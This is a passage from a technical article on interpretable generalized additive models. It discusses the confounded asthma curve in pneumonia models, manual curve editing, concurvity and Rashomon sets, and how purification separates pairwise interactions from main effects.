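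The curve also suggests that, among recorded patients who were otherwise alike, those with asthma died less often. This is probably true for asthma, but the curve is only approximate evidence, since it depends on a limited sample, the training settings and which other features are in the model.

The condition "otherwise alike" matters more than it may seem to. Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models*, show that a feature can have a steep curve even if it carries no information about the outcome by itself. Their 2026 slides on the paper give a small example. Let $y$ be the outcome and $d$ an unrelated disturbance, and let the two features be

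$$x_1 = y + d, \qquad x_2 = d.$$

The best additive model is $x_1 - x_2$, which equals $y$ exactly. The curve for $x_2$ is a straight line with slope −1, but $x_2$ alone carries no information about $y$. The model uses it only to remove the disturbance from $x_1$. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor.

Clark and colleagues propose to measure how each contribution varies together with the whole score $F$:

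$$a_j = \frac{\text{Cov}(f_j, F)}{\text{Var}(F)}.$$

In the example, $a_1 = \text{Cov}(y+d,\,y)/\text{Var}(y) = 1$ and $a_2 = \text{Cov}(-d,\,y)/\text{Var}(y) = 0$, so the suppressor drops out. This helps someone looking for risk factors but would mislead someone checking the model, because a wrong value of $x_2$ still changes the prediction. The slides also report a feature that carries some information about death but that a hospital mortality model uses in the opposite direction.

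The curve reflects the care patients received. It does not support the dangerous conclusion that asthma protects patients, or that a patient with asthma can safely stay at home. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of patients with asthma die when they go straight to intensive care and that 20% would die at home. A model trained on the hospital's records correctly predicts 5%. If doctors then send these patients home because the prediction is low, 20% of them die.

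Testing the model on more patients from the same hospitals would not reveal the problem, because those with asthma would have received intensive care too. The asthma rule even improves the test score. To estimate the risk for asthma patients treated at home, researchers would need data on similar patients treated at home, or explicit assumptions about how doctors choose treatments.

Researchers make this kind of mistake in published work. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists three claims from applied papers: that a feature caused a prediction, that raising it by one unit would change the prediction by the size of its contribution, and that it matters more than another feature for the underlying phenomenon. According to the paper, no standard attribution method supports any of these claims without strong extra assumptions. That is a little too strict for additive models, because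 their curves show exactly how changing an input changes the prediction. Reading that change requires comparing two points on the curve, since a feature's contribution is the curve's height at one point and doesn't show its slope.

### Jumps at 67, 86 and 100

The age curve is flat at about −0.27 from 18 to 50. It rises slowly until 66 and then quickly, crossing zero at about 70 and reaching 0.20 at 82 and 0.35 at 86. With a baseline risk of 10% and every other contribution at zero, the predicted risk of death is 7.8% for a 40-year-old and 13.6% for an 86-year-old.

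The age curve also has a small jump at 67, another at about 86, and a drop above 100. One more year of age should make little difference by itself, so a real jump suggests that something else changes at that age and that the model has no feature for it.

Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement causes the jump at 67. People who stop working at around 65 may become less active, change their health insurance or wait longer before seeing a doctor, and pneumonia is much more dangerous when treated late. Resampled models vary fairly little at these ages, which suggests that the jump is real. The retirement explanation is less certain, since it would fit a jump at 65 better. One could test it by adding employment and insurance to the model, which should shrink the jump if they are responsible.

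The jump at 86 might mean that doctors treat patients over 85 differently, but the resampled models vary more there, so it could also be an artifact. Caruana and colleagues suggest training on another sample to see whether the jump persists. They think the drop above 100 is probably not real, because the data contain very few patients over 95 and a flat line would fit about as well. But people who reach 100 may be unusually robust, so the drop could be real, and the curve alone isn't enough to tell.

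### Editing a curve by hand

Each curve is part of the formula, so editing a curve changes the model without retraining. Caruana and colleagues propose either setting the asthma curve to zero or redrawing it so that asthma raises the predicted risk.

Wang and colleagues built a visual editor for this purpose, which an earlier demonstration paper, *GAM Changer* (2021), also describes. A user can select part of a curve and drag it up or down, flatten it, replace it with a straight line or force it to rise. To force a rise, the program makes the smallest change that removes every dip, giving more weight to bins with more patients. For example, suppose four neighboring bins have scores of 0.5, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.9, and the middle two contain 30 and 10 patients. The program gives both middle bins their weighted average, $(30 \times 0.7 + 10 \times 0.6)/40 = 0.675$, and leaves the other two unchanged.

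A physician on the team used the editor on a sepsis model with data from 26,564 children, a fifth of the records held out for testing. The temperature curve had a peak at 96°F, which has no physiological explanation, and a dip between 103 and 104°F. The team suspected that doctors delay treatment in that range to see whether fever medicine works. The model's label records whether a child received sepsis treatment, so a delay can look like a lower risk. The physician removed both the peak and the dip, along with smaller dips at higher temperatures, because the model could miss a sick child whose temperature fell in one of them. At the time of the paper, a large hospital was due to use an adapted version.

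Physicians also smoothed the pneumonia model's age curve between 81 and 87, so that risk rises gradually. This removed the jump at 86 that Caruana and colleagues had wanted to test on new data. If doctors treat patients over 85 differently, the edit hides the difference, even though the smooth curve looks more sensible.

Engineers also edit models this way. *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* (2026) trains a model to predict sideways ground movement in earthquakes, then edits the learned curves for features whose physics is well understood.

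An editor corrects only the curves they notice, and other curves may carry part of the same effect. The pneumonia data also include wheezing, which many people with asthma have. Suppose that intensive care lowers the logit of patients with asthma by 0.8, and that training split this into −0.5 for asthma and −0.3 for wheezing. After an editor sets the asthma curve to zero, a wheezing patient with asthma still gets −0.3 for intensive care they may not receive. Deleting the asthma feature and retraining could be worse, because the wheezing curve might then take over most of the missing effect.

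Wang and colleagues' editor helps users notice such overlaps. When someone selects part of a curve, it compares the affected patients with all patients on every other feature and lists the features with the largest differences first. For example, an edit for the oldest patients affects more women than men. The editor does not correct the other curves.

The right height for a redrawn curve is also unknown. Setting the asthma curve to zero removes asthma's effect on the prediction, which still understates these patients' risk if asthma makes untreated pneumonia more dangerous. A positive value would be safer, but the records contain little evidence about how large it should be. The test score can't be used to choose the value either, because a correct edit will probably lower it. Seven data scientists who tried the editor found it easy to use, but that doesn't show that edited models are safer.

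### How well people read the plots

Some people have trouble reading a line graph. For *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots* (2024), Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues recruited 83 people online and excluded the 26 who missed any of five standard questions about reading line graphs. The remaining 57 rated how much mental effort 144 shape plots took. The number of peaks and valleys in a curve explained 86.4% of the variation in the average ratings. This suggests that a jagged EBM curve takes more effort to read than a smooth spline of the same feature. The study measured effort, using plots without any context, so it does not show whether people drew the right conclusions.

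Rosenberger, Schröppel and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Rashomon Effect*, asked 108 people with management experience to act as managers of a bicycle-rental company. After a tutorial, each participant wrote five insights based on an EBM's plots. The average insight scored about 1.9 out of 6, and most only described the plot, for example that rentals increase toward the evening. Insights scored higher for detail, context and combining several variables, so a low score doesn't mean that an insight was wrong. Participants still rated the models as very useful, which suggests that people can feel well informed by a plot without getting much from it.

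*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* reports a study that did mark answers as right or wrong. Its 25 participants answered multiple-choice questions about how the hour of the day affects predicted bicycle rentals. One format had separate curves for different conditions, such as working days and days off, and the other had a single curve plus heatmaps for pairwise terms. Participants got 54% right with the separate curves and 34% with the heatmaps, but the comparison is not quite fair because the separate curves always came first, after a warm-up. Even with the separate curves, people who had just read instructions got nearly half the answers wrong, though they had got 83% right on a simpler synthetic model.

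*Explanation Navigator*, a 2026 study, describes mistakes closer to the asthma problem. Participants saw several kinds of explanation, including curves of how one person's prediction changes as a feature varies. All of them tried to judge which features mattered most from the slope or shape of these curves, which do not show that. When they saw a list of contributions, four participants took the sign and size of a contribution to indicate which way to change the feature. The pneumonia model's age curve shows why this fails. At 60, the contribution of age is negative, but each further year still raises the predicted risk.

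## Correlated features: different curves, same predictions

Asthma and wheezing often occur together, so a pneumonia model can divide their shared effect between two curves in more than one way. If two features always move together, the division is completely arbitrary. Suppose a dataset contains the same measurement twice, so that $x_2 = x_1$ for every patient. Then for any function $h$,

$$\bigl(f_1(x_1) + h(x_1)\bigr) + \bigl(f_2(x_2) - h(x_2)\bigr) = f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2).$$

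Centering doesn't help, because $h$ can have any shape. These five models all have a logit equal to the shared measurement:

| Curve for $x_1$ | Curve for $x_2$ | Logit at $x_1 = x_2 = 1$ | Logit at $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | $x_2$ | 1 | 0 |
| $0.5x_1$ | $0.5x_2$ | 1 | 0.5 |
| $3x_1$ | $-2x_2$ | 1 | 3 |
| $-2x_1$ | $3x_2$ | 1 | −2 |

In the fourth model, risk rises with $x_1$ and falls with $x_2$, and in the fifth it is the other way round. We can't determine from the patient data which model is right. Unlike equivalent versions of a softmax classifier, which agree on every possible input, these two models give different predictions if one of the two instruments later breaks and reads 0.

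### Concurvity

Statisticians call this problem concurvity. Siems, Ripken and colleagues (2023), in *Curve Your Enthusiasm*, define it as the existence of a constant $c_0$ and functions $g_1, \dots, g_d$, not all zero, with

$$c_0 + g_1(x_1) + \dots + g_d(x_d) = 0$$

for every row of the data. Anyone can add a multiple of these functions to the model's curves, and of $c_0$ to its intercept, without changing a prediction. If all the $g_j$ are straight lines, this is multicollinearity, the familiar problem of linear regression.

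The correlation coefficient can miss concurvity entirely. In an example from Siems and colleagues, $x_1$ is normally distributed with mean zero and $x_2 = |x_1|$. The two features are uncorrelated, yet $|x_1| - x_2 = 0$ in every row. When the target was $x_2$, a NAM used both features, and their contributions had a correlation of 0.92. Siems and colleagues also say that neither multicollinearity nor concurvity implies the other. This is true only for unusual families of curves, because multicollinear features also have concurvity whenever the curves can be straight lines.

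Exact concurvity is rare in real data, but near-concurvity is common and almost as troublesome. If two standardized features have correlation $\rho$, the logits $x_1$ and $0.5x_1 + 0.5x_2$ differ by $0.5(x_1 - x_2)$, which has a standard deviation of 0.22 when $\rho = 0.9$ and 0.07 when $\rho = 0.99$. For a predicted probability near 50%, a logit difference of 0.07 changes the probability by less than two percentage points. Telling the two models apart with reasonable confidence takes about 300 patients at a correlation of 0.9 and about 3,000 at 0.99, and more if the outcome is rare.

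Very flexible curves can create concurvity between unrelated features. *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) points out that a network only has to interpolate a finite sample. If every patient has a different age, a wiggly enough curve of age can pass through every patient's cholesterol level. Limiting how wiggly the curves can be therefore affects both their smoothness and how well the data determine them.

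### A penalty on correlated contributions

Siems and colleagues add a penalty to the training loss, equal to $\lambda$ times the average absolute correlation between pairs of contributions:

$$R_\perp = \frac{2}{d(d-1)} \sum_{i<j} \bigl|\text{Corr}(f_i(x_i), f_j(x_j))\bigr|.$$

Contributions with no pairwise correlation cannot cancel one another. The variance of their sum is the sum of their variances, so the total can be constant only if every contribution is constant.

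This does not make the curves unique. When Siems and colleagues trained penalized NAMs on two identical features, some runs relied on the first feature and others on the second. The curves can also remain badly misleading. Let $x_1 = x_2$ be spread evenly between −1 and 1, let the target be $x_1$, and take

$$f_1 = \tfrac12\bigl(x_1 + 2|x_1| - 1\bigr), \qquad f_2 = \tfrac12\bigl(x_2 - 2|x_2| + 1\bigr).$$

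$f_1$ and $f_2$ add up to the target exactly, and their correlation is zero, so the penalty is zero. Yet $f_1$ falls until 0 and then rises, while $f_2$ does the opposite. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* reports this kind of leftover dependence in trained NAMs and suggests penalizing nonlinear dependence rather than correlation.

On real data, Siems and colleagues looked most closely at California house prices, using data on 20,640 small census areas. They trained 60 NAMs with the penalty and 60 without. In the unpenalized models, the curves for population and number of households largely canceled each other. The penalty made both contributions small and left the curve for median income almost unchanged. As the penalty got stronger, $R_\perp$ fell from about 0.2 to 0.05, while the validation error rose from 0.59 to 0.66. The average test error was about 0.58 for the 60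 models without the penalty and 0.64 for the 60 with it.

The paper says this reduces concurvity without significantly compromising accuracy, which seems generous. In Koike's comparison on the same dataset, replacing straight lines with an EBM cut the error by 0.18, so the penalty gives up about a third of that improvement. This may be because the penalty also rules out some correct answers. If prices depend on two correlated features, the true contributions are correlated too, and the penalty pushes the model away from them. Latitude and longitude are strongly correlated in California, and with the penalty their importance split into two clusters across runs, with some runs relying more on one coordinate and some on the other, even though a location needs both.

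In an artificial dataset with seven features, the target depends directly on $X_1$, $X_5$ and $X_6$, but $X_5$ is almost exactly the square of $X_3$. In the best NAM trained without a penalty, $X_2$ and $X_4$ ranked above $X_5$. With the correlation penalty, the three true features ranked first, although $X_2$ (0.070) was not far behind $X_5$ (0.088). They also ranked first with an L1 penalty, which favors models with fewer features. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* then used data from the same formula to train NAMs on three features each. The error was 0.528 with the true features and 0.539 with $X_3$ in place of $X_5$, and noise alone accounts for 0.5, so a modeler who didn't know the formula would have little reason to prefer the true set.

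### Fitting algorithms that disagree

The fitting algorithm can also affect which curves a reader sees. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2020) compared several ways of fitting additive models on ten datasets. EBMs, boosted one-split trees, splines and the fused lasso had the four best average AUCs, all between 0.864 and 0.866. The fused lasso penalizes changes in a curve's height, which produces flat stretches.

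Their curves could still contradict one another. The COMPAS dataset records whether 6,172 defendants in Florida reoffended. Splines and the fused lasso gave race a clear effect on this dataset. A variant of the EBM that always improves the most useful feature next, instead of taking the features in turn, gave it almost none. Risk also rose steeply with length of stay in the splines, while the fused lasso's curve was flat. The three models had AUCs of 0.743, 0.742 and 0.745.

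The EBM variant is sparse, meaning it concentrates its effects on a few features. A flat curve for race in such a model is poor evidence that race and the outcome are unrelated, because correlated features may already account for the effect. Sparsity can also make predictions worse for small groups. Chang and colleagues measured this on census income data, and the table gives the increase in loss relative to the ordinary EBM.

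| Group (people) | Sparse EBM | EBM without race |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone (32,561) | 5.3% | 0.2% |
| White (27,816) | 5.2% | 0.0% |
| Black (3,124) | 5.4% | 1.0% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander (1,039) | 5.6% | 0.7% |
| Native American (311) | 7.1% | 5.6% |
| Other (271) | 19.1% | 1.0% |

Removing race barely changes the overall loss, but the loss for Native Americans rises by 5.6%. The figures for the smallest groups are noisy, and the COMPAS results for 31 Asian and 11 Native American defendants go in opposite directions. Still, a feature that matters only for a small group adds little to the overall score, so a sparse model can easily drop it.

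Correlation does not explain all the disagreement. Smooth splines, for example, blurred the drop at a PF ratio of 332 in the intensive-care data. Chang and colleagues replaced the labels in real datasets with labels generated by models whose curves they knew. Each algorithm did best when the labels came from a model of its own kind. The tree-based models learned a jump in the blood-pressure curve at 225 and a drop at 175 even when the true curve was smooth. This weakens the idea that the breaks near those values in the real data come from doctors' treatment thresholds.

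### Mapping the set of good models

Instead of choosing one model, researchers can describe all the good ones, which they call the Rashomon set. Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models*, include every model whose loss is within a chosen margin of the best, typically 1%. Their curves are steps with fixed bins, so a vector $\omega$ of step heights defines a model. Near the best vector $\omega^*$, the set is roughly an ellipsoid:

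$$\tfrac12(\omega - \omega^*)^\top H\,(\omega - \omega^*) \le \text{allowed increase in loss},$$

where the matrix $H$ holds the second derivatives of the loss. The method starts from this ellipsoid and improves it by gradient descent.

Concurvity stretches the ellipsoid. For two strongly positively correlated, standardized features with straight-line curves, raising one slope and lowering the other changes the loss much less than raising both. At a correlation of 0.9, the ellipsoid is about 4.4 times as long in the direction where the slopes move oppositely as in the direction where they move together. At 0.99, it is about 14 times as long.

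Some conclusions hold across the whole set of good models. In a diabetes dataset, glucose remained important even in the good model that relied on it least. The details of a curve can vary between models. Zhong and colleagues drew 10,000 models for the intensive-care data and looked at a dip near a PF ratio of 330. The dip appeared in 7,012 of them, and in some of the others the curve jumped upward instead. The bin at that point holds only 0.012% of patients, about three people in a dataset of this size. It is almost certainly not the bin with all the filled-in values at 332, so this result doesn't cast doubt on the drop there.

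A user can also check manual edits against the set. Zhong and colleagues found a good diabetes model whose blood-pressure curve falls throughout, as a user might want. When they tried to remove a jump near 60 by raising the curve to the left of the jump, the edited model fell outside the set, and the closest good model kept a small jump.

The difference in likelihood that a fixed 1% margin in loss allows depends on the dataset's size and average loss. With an average loss of about 0.3 and 24,508 patients, the margin includes models under which the recorded outcomes are about $e^{74}$ times less likely than under the best model. Such models may predict almost as well, but the data support them much less than the best model.

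### What uncertainty bands miss

Many plots draw a band around each curve. The band's meaning depends on how the modeler computed it, and it may not show all the uncertainty that the data leave.

Retraining on the same data from different random starts shows how much the curves depend on chance in training. But a spline fit with a unique solution gives the same curves every time, even if splitting the effect differently between two features would predict almost as well.

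Bootstrap bands come from refitting the model to random resamples of the patients. *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines* (Fang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes the purpose of these bands as estimating how much the predictions would change with a new dataset. The paper derives bands for the same purpose without resampling, using a modified EBM that averages its trees instead of adding them up. Its theory covers numerical outcomes and assumes that the true function is additive and that the features have a joint density bounded away from zero. Duplicated features violate the density assumption.

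Bootstrap bands also depend on how the fitting algorithm chooses between equally good fits. If a program always uses the earlier of two identical columns, every refit gives the whole effect to $x_1$ and none to $x_2$, so both bands are narrow. Swapping the columns swaps the curves, but the bands stay just as narrow. Zhong and colleagues likewise found that bootstrap refits could be too similar to one another to map the set of good models.

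A Bayesian model should do better, because its posterior distribution weights all curves by their plausibility. But *Improving Neural Additive Models with Bayesian Principles* (Bouchiat, Immer and colleagues, 2023) approximates the posterior by treating the features' networks as independent of one another. Each band then shows how uncertain a curve would be if all the other curves were known. This makes the bands too narrow for correlated features, and least reliable for strongly correlated ones, where readers need them most. For two standardized features with correlation $\rho$ and straight-line curves, and ignoring the prior, each band has $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ times the correct width, which is 44% at a correlation of 0.9 and 14% at 0.99.

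Even if both bands are correct, a reader can't see from them that one curve must fall if the other rises. Plotting the combined contribution of correlated features helps, since the data often determine the sum well. *The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models Might Be Groups* (2025) similarly scores the importance of features as a group. In one of its synthetic tests, a feature and a slightly noisy copy of it had nearly opposite curves and equal importance. In the model $3x_1 - 2x_2$ with identical features, the contributions sum to $x_1$, so separate scores would make the features look three times and two times as important as they are together.

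### Choosing among the curves

The ambiguity is worse for some features than for others. Di Cecco fitted additive models to the California data by several unrelated methods, using both networks and trees. The curves for median income matched over the whole range, and those for house age, latitude and longitude matched wherever data were plentiful. For average rooms and average bedrooms, which have a correlation above 0.8, Di Cecco warns that the data determine the sum of the two curves but not each curve separately, and that the agreement between methods partly reflects a shared bias toward smooth curves.

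Whichever of these models a bank uses, that model's curves still describe it exactly, which is what an auditor needs. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* accepts that a single reproducible model may be enough for automating decisions, but recommends showing several models to experts who want to learn about the data.

Penalties and sparsity select among equally accurate models by a rule, such as the least correlated contributions or the fewest features, and the rule may have nothing to do with how the outcome arises. Rosenberger and colleagues propose personalizing the choice. Some users may prefer a few complicated curves and others many simple ones, but neither preference is evidence about patients. For asthma and wheezing, the useful evidence would come from patients who have one without the other.

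## Features that interact: what a sum of curves cannot say

Two features interact if the effect of one on the score depends on the value of the other. The score is then not a function of the first plus a function of the second, so there may be no set of curves that fits, however much data there is. With correlated features, by contrast, many sets of curves can fit the data equally well.

### Two yes-or-no features

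The smallest examples have two features that are either off (0) or on (1):

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Score for "exactly one is on" | Score for "both are on" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In any sum of curves, turning $x_1$ on changes the score by the same amount whether $x_2$ is off or on, so

$$f(1,1) - f(0,1) - f(1,0) + f(0,0) = 0.$$

The left side is −2 for "exactly one is on" and 1 for "both are on", so neither score is additive.

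Suppose the four combinations of $x_1$ and $x_2$ are equally common, and the score is 1 when exactly one feature is on and 0 otherwise. The score then averages 1/2 whether $x_1$ is off or on, and the same holds for $x_2$. Both main effects are therefore zero, and the additive model with the smallest squared error is the constant 1/2. Its two flat curves would suggest that neither feature matters, although together they determine the score completely.

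"Both are on" is the product $x_1x_2$. Writing each feature as 1/2 plus its deviation from 1/2 and multiplying out gives

$$x_1x_2 = \tfrac14 + \tfrac12\left(x_1 - \tfrac12\right) + \tfrac12\left(x_2 - \tfrac12\right) + \left(x_1 - \tfrac12\right)\left(x_2 - \tfrac12\right).$$

The second and third terms are the main effects, and the last is the interaction. Each of the three is 1/4 or −1/4, so each has a variance of 1/16. They are uncorrelated, so the total variance is 3/16, and the main effects account for two thirds of it.

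An additive model can therefore explain most of the variance and still describe each feature's effect wrongly. Its curve for $x_1$ rises by 1/2, but turning $x_1$ on actually changes the score by either 0 or 1, depending on $x_2$.

### The same function in two populations

Now let $x_2$ be on for a share $p$ of patients, independently of $x_1$. For "both are on", the average score is 0 when $x_1$ is off and $p$ when $x_1$ is on. If $x_1$ is on for a share $q$ of patients, its main effect is $p(x_1 - q)$. For "exactly one is on", the average goes from $p$ when $x_1$ is off to $1-p$ when $x_1$ is on, a change of $1-2p$.

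| Share with $x_2$ on | Rise in the $x_1$ curve, "both are on" | Rise in the $x_1$ curve, "exactly one is on" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.8 |

Two hospitals could thus fit additive models to the same underlying function and get curves for $x_1$ that slope in opposite directions. A researcher might look for a medical difference between the hospitals when they differ only in how common $x_2$ is. If the function were additive, a change in $p$ would shift the centered curves up or down without changing their shapes.

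Whether features interact also depends on the scale. If the logit is −2 with both features off, −1 with either one on, and 0 with both on, each feature adds exactly 1 and there is no interaction. The corresponding probabilities are 0.12, 0.27 and 0.50, so turning on the first feature adds 15 percentage points when the second is off and 23 when it is on. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2019) discusses a similar puzzle. The product $x_1x_2$ of two positive numbers contains an interaction, but its logarithm, $\log x_1 + \log x_2$, does not.

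### Moving effects between a pair and its curves

The obvious remedy is to add a function of both features to the model:

$$F = b + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + f_{12}(x_1, x_2).$$

But $f_{12}$ can also contain any function of $x_1$ or $x_2$ alone, so the terms are no longer identifiable. Lengerich and colleagues show that tables for AND, OR and "exactly one" (XOR) can all describe the same function once the curves are adjusted. For "both are on",

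$$x_1x_2 = x_1 + x_2 - \text{OR} = \tfrac12 x_1 + \tfrac12 x_2 - \tfrac12\,\text{XOR}.$$

The curve for $x_1$ rises by 0, 1 or 1/2 in these three versions. Even its direction can change. *SCAN* (2026) gives the example

$$x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2 = -x_1 + x_2 + x_1(x_2 + 2).$$

The functional ANOVA decomposition settles the matter with a rule. It splits a function into a constant, a main effect for each feature, a term for each pair, and so on, and no term may contain anything that a function of fewer of its features could express. For a pair, this means that every row and every column of $f_{12}$ must average to zero:

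$$\sum_{x_2} w(x_1,x_2)\,f_{12}(x_1,x_2) = 0 \text{ for every } x_1, \qquad \sum_{x_1} w(x_1,x_2)\,f_{12}(x_1,x_2) = 0 \text{ for every } x_2,$$

where $w$ is the share of the population in each cell. With two features, $b + f_1 + f_2$ is then the additive model with the smallest squared error, and $f_{12}$ is exactly what it misses. As *Bayesian Additive Regression Trees for functional ANOVA model* (2025) notes, the result depends on the distribution one chooses for $w$.

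### Purifying a table

In a model made of steps, such as an EBM, the pair term is a table with one number for each combination of bins. Lengerich and colleagues' algorithm, which they call purification, moves effects out of the table without changing any prediction:

1. Subtract each row's weighted average from the row and add it to the first feature's curve.
2. Do the same with the columns and the second feature's curve.
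3. Repeat until all the averages are zero.
4. Center the two curves and add their averages to the intercept.

In a version of the "both are on" example with correlated features, 40% of patients have both features on, 40% have both off, 10% have only the first on, and 10% have only the second on. At the start, the table contains the whole function and the curves are flat.

| Step | Rise in the $x_1$ curve | Rise in the $x_2$ curve | Table at (0,0), (0,1), (1,0), (1,1) |
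|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 1 |
| Rows | 0.80 | 0 | 0, 0, −0.80, 0.20 |
| Columns | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.16, −0.16, −0.64, 0.04 |
| Rows again | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.06, −0.26, −0.54, 0.14 |
| Columns again | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.12, −0.31, −0.49, 0.08 |
| Limit | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.10, −0.40, −0.40, 0.10 |

The 0.80 after the first step is the difference in average score between patients with and without $x_1$. Part of this difference comes from $x_2$, which most patients with $x_1$ also have, and the later steps move that part to the curve for $x_2$. Starting with the columns gives the same limit.

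With equal weights, a single pass over the rows and columns is enough. For other weights, Lengerich and colleagues state a theorem that the amount left to move halves at every iteration. The theorem can't hold for strongly correlated features. In the example, each step multiplies the remaining amount by 0.6, the correlation between the two features. At a correlation of 0.9, halving it would take nearly seven steps. This matters little in practice, because the algorithm still converges and each step takes little compute.

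Strong correlation is a more serious problem, because it makes interactions hard to tell from curves. *When Are Neural Interaction Discoveries Real?* (2026) makes this point in general terms, and the product of two standard normal features with correlation $\rho$ shows how large the effect can be. The best pair of curves explains a share $4\rho^2/(1+\rho^2)^2$ of the product's variance, which is 0% at a correlation of 0, 64% at 0.5 and 99% at 0.9. The share reaches 100% when the features are identical, because $x_1x_2$ is then $x_1^2$, a curve in one feature.

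InterpretML has a purification function. For a model with several classes, the function also shifts the class scores so that they sum to zero. This picks one of the many equivalent versions of a softmax classifier, but it doesn't include the check on direction in Zhang and colleagues' method. For neural networks, whose pair terms are not tables, the R package *ONAM* separates main effects from interactions after training.

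### What purification changed on real data

Lengerich and colleagues purified two kinds of model fitted to several datasets: boosted trees with two levels of splits, and EBMs with pairs. The boosted trees can represent pairwise interactions but don't separate main effects from them. The EBMs fit their single-feature curves before the pairs.

On California house prices, the boosted trees' table for latitude and longitude had its highest values in the Pacific Ocean. Those values disappeared after purification, which moved the effects of the Los Angeles and San Francisco areas into the separate curves for latitude and longitude. The model's predictions did not change, so reading the table as a map of prices would have been a mistake.

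On intensive care records, purification hardly changed the EBM's age curve, but it considerably changed the curve for blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function, because that feature was in many pairs. So fitting the curves first had not kept all the main effects out of the pairs. Some purified curves were also more jagged than the originals, because purification moved noise into them that had been hidden in the tables. Near a urea level of 50, the curve's shape depended on whether cells were weighted by their frequency in the data or weighted equally.

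For describing a particular population, weights taken from the data are usually better than equal weights, which give rare combinations, where the model has learned little, as much influence as common ones. But curves purified with one hospital's weights do not carry over to another hospital, as the two-hospital example shows.

Purification also changes the interpretation of an earlier simulation study. Wright, Ziegler and König tested whether random forests can find interactions between genetic variants, using formulas such as $x_1x_2$ ("interaction only") and $x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2$ ("synergistic"). After purification with equal weights, the interaction is equally strong in both formulas, but the main effects are 0.5 in the first and 1.5 in the second, so even the "interaction only" formula has main effects. Wright, Ziegler and König drew a pessimistic conclusion about random forests, but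 Lengerich and colleagues conclude instead that the forests find an interaction more readily when its features have strong main effects.

### Choosing which pairs to include

With $d$ features there are $d(d-1)/2$ possible pairs, or 435 for 30 features. Kishimoto and colleagues found that neural additive models with a network for every pair could not run on more than about 100 features. In *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions*, Lou, Caruana and colleagues (2013) proposed including only selected pairs, each of which a reader can view as a heatmap. The pneumonia model used this approach, with ten pairwise terms.

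FAST, a method for ranking pairs of features, starts from the errors that remain after fitting the curves. For each pair, it cuts both features once, dividing the data into four quadrants, and predicts the average remaining error in each. It tries all positions of the two cuts and scores the pair by the largest reduction in squared error.

The function "exactly one is on" shows why the method cuts both features together. After the best additive fit, the remaining errors are −1/2, 1/2, 1/2 and −1/2. A cut on one feature alone leaves an average error of zero on both sides, so an algorithm that looks for one good cut at a time finds no improvement. Cutting on both features removes all the error. A common shortcut also misses this pair, because it considers a pair only if both features already have main effects.

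FAST can try every position quickly because it stores cumulative totals. Once it computes the total error in one quadrant, it gets the other three by subtraction. On a synthetic problem with 10,000 rows and ten features, fitting the curves took about ten seconds and ranking all the pairs took less than one more. The most accurate competing method took almost a week. FAST ranked ten of the eleven true pairs at the top and placed the eleventh below a false pair. On harder problems with 100 features, it needed about a million rows to rank pairs reasonably well.

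After ranking, Lou and colleagues keep the curves fixed and fit the chosen pairs to the remaining errors. These are their results on five of the ten datasets they tried, with root mean squared error for the first two and the percentage of wrong predictions for the others:

| Dataset | Straight lines | Curves | Curves and pairs | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telecommunications | 30.41 | 21.62 | 10.59 | 11.38 |
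| California house prices | 7.28 | 5.76 | 5.00 | 4.90 |
| Letter recognition | 27.54 | 17.84 | 8.62 | 6.16 |
| Spam | 6.22 | 5.09 | 4.78 | 4.76 |
| Particle physics | 30.02 | 28.83 | 28.20 | 28.48 |

Adding pairs of features halved the error on two datasets and helped much less on the other three. Across all ten datasets, the models with pairs were about as accurate as random forests. But some of them had 1,000 pairs, and a reader is unlikely to study that many heatmaps.

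The results support adding pairs more strongly than they support using FAST to choose them. The telecommunications data have fewer than 1,200 possible pairs, so 1,000 random pairs include most of them. Those random pairs did almost as well as FAST's (11.37). A dataset with 5,000 features and 12.5 million possible pairs is a better test. There the error was 3.95% with curves alone, 3.53% with random pairs and 2.91% with FAST's pairs, although the standard deviations were around half a percentage point.

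FAST is still the standard method in InterpretML. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (Jia, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes an alternative that uses a large network pretrained on many synthetic tables. The method fits this network to the dataset, finds the groups of features that most often interact in its predictions, and adds those groups to an EBM. On 79 small datasets, it had an average rank of 3.5 out of nine for absolute error and 3.1 for F1, compared with 4.6 and 3.8 for FAST. Ranks don't show how much the error fell. The method can also choose groups of three features, which FAST cannot, so better pairs may not fully explain the gain.

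Groups of more than two features often add little. *Sparse Interaction Additive Networks via Feature Interaction Detection and Sparse Selection* (Enouen and Liu, 2022) compares neural additive models limited to groups of different sizes. On bicycle rentals, the squared error was 0.387 with single features, 0.127 with pairs, 0.125 with groups of up to three and 0.149 with groups of up to five. On household energy use, interactions raised the error from 0.718 to 0.763 with pairs and 0.808 with groups of three. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) builds each pairwise term by multiplying two one-feature splines. In its early experiments, adding pairs to the single-feature curves improved results on every dataset tried, but adding groups of three brought no significant improvement.

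### A curve with heatmaps beside it

In a model with pairs, the part of the score that involves feature $j$ is

$$f_j(x_j) + \sum_k f_{jk}(x_j, x_k),$$

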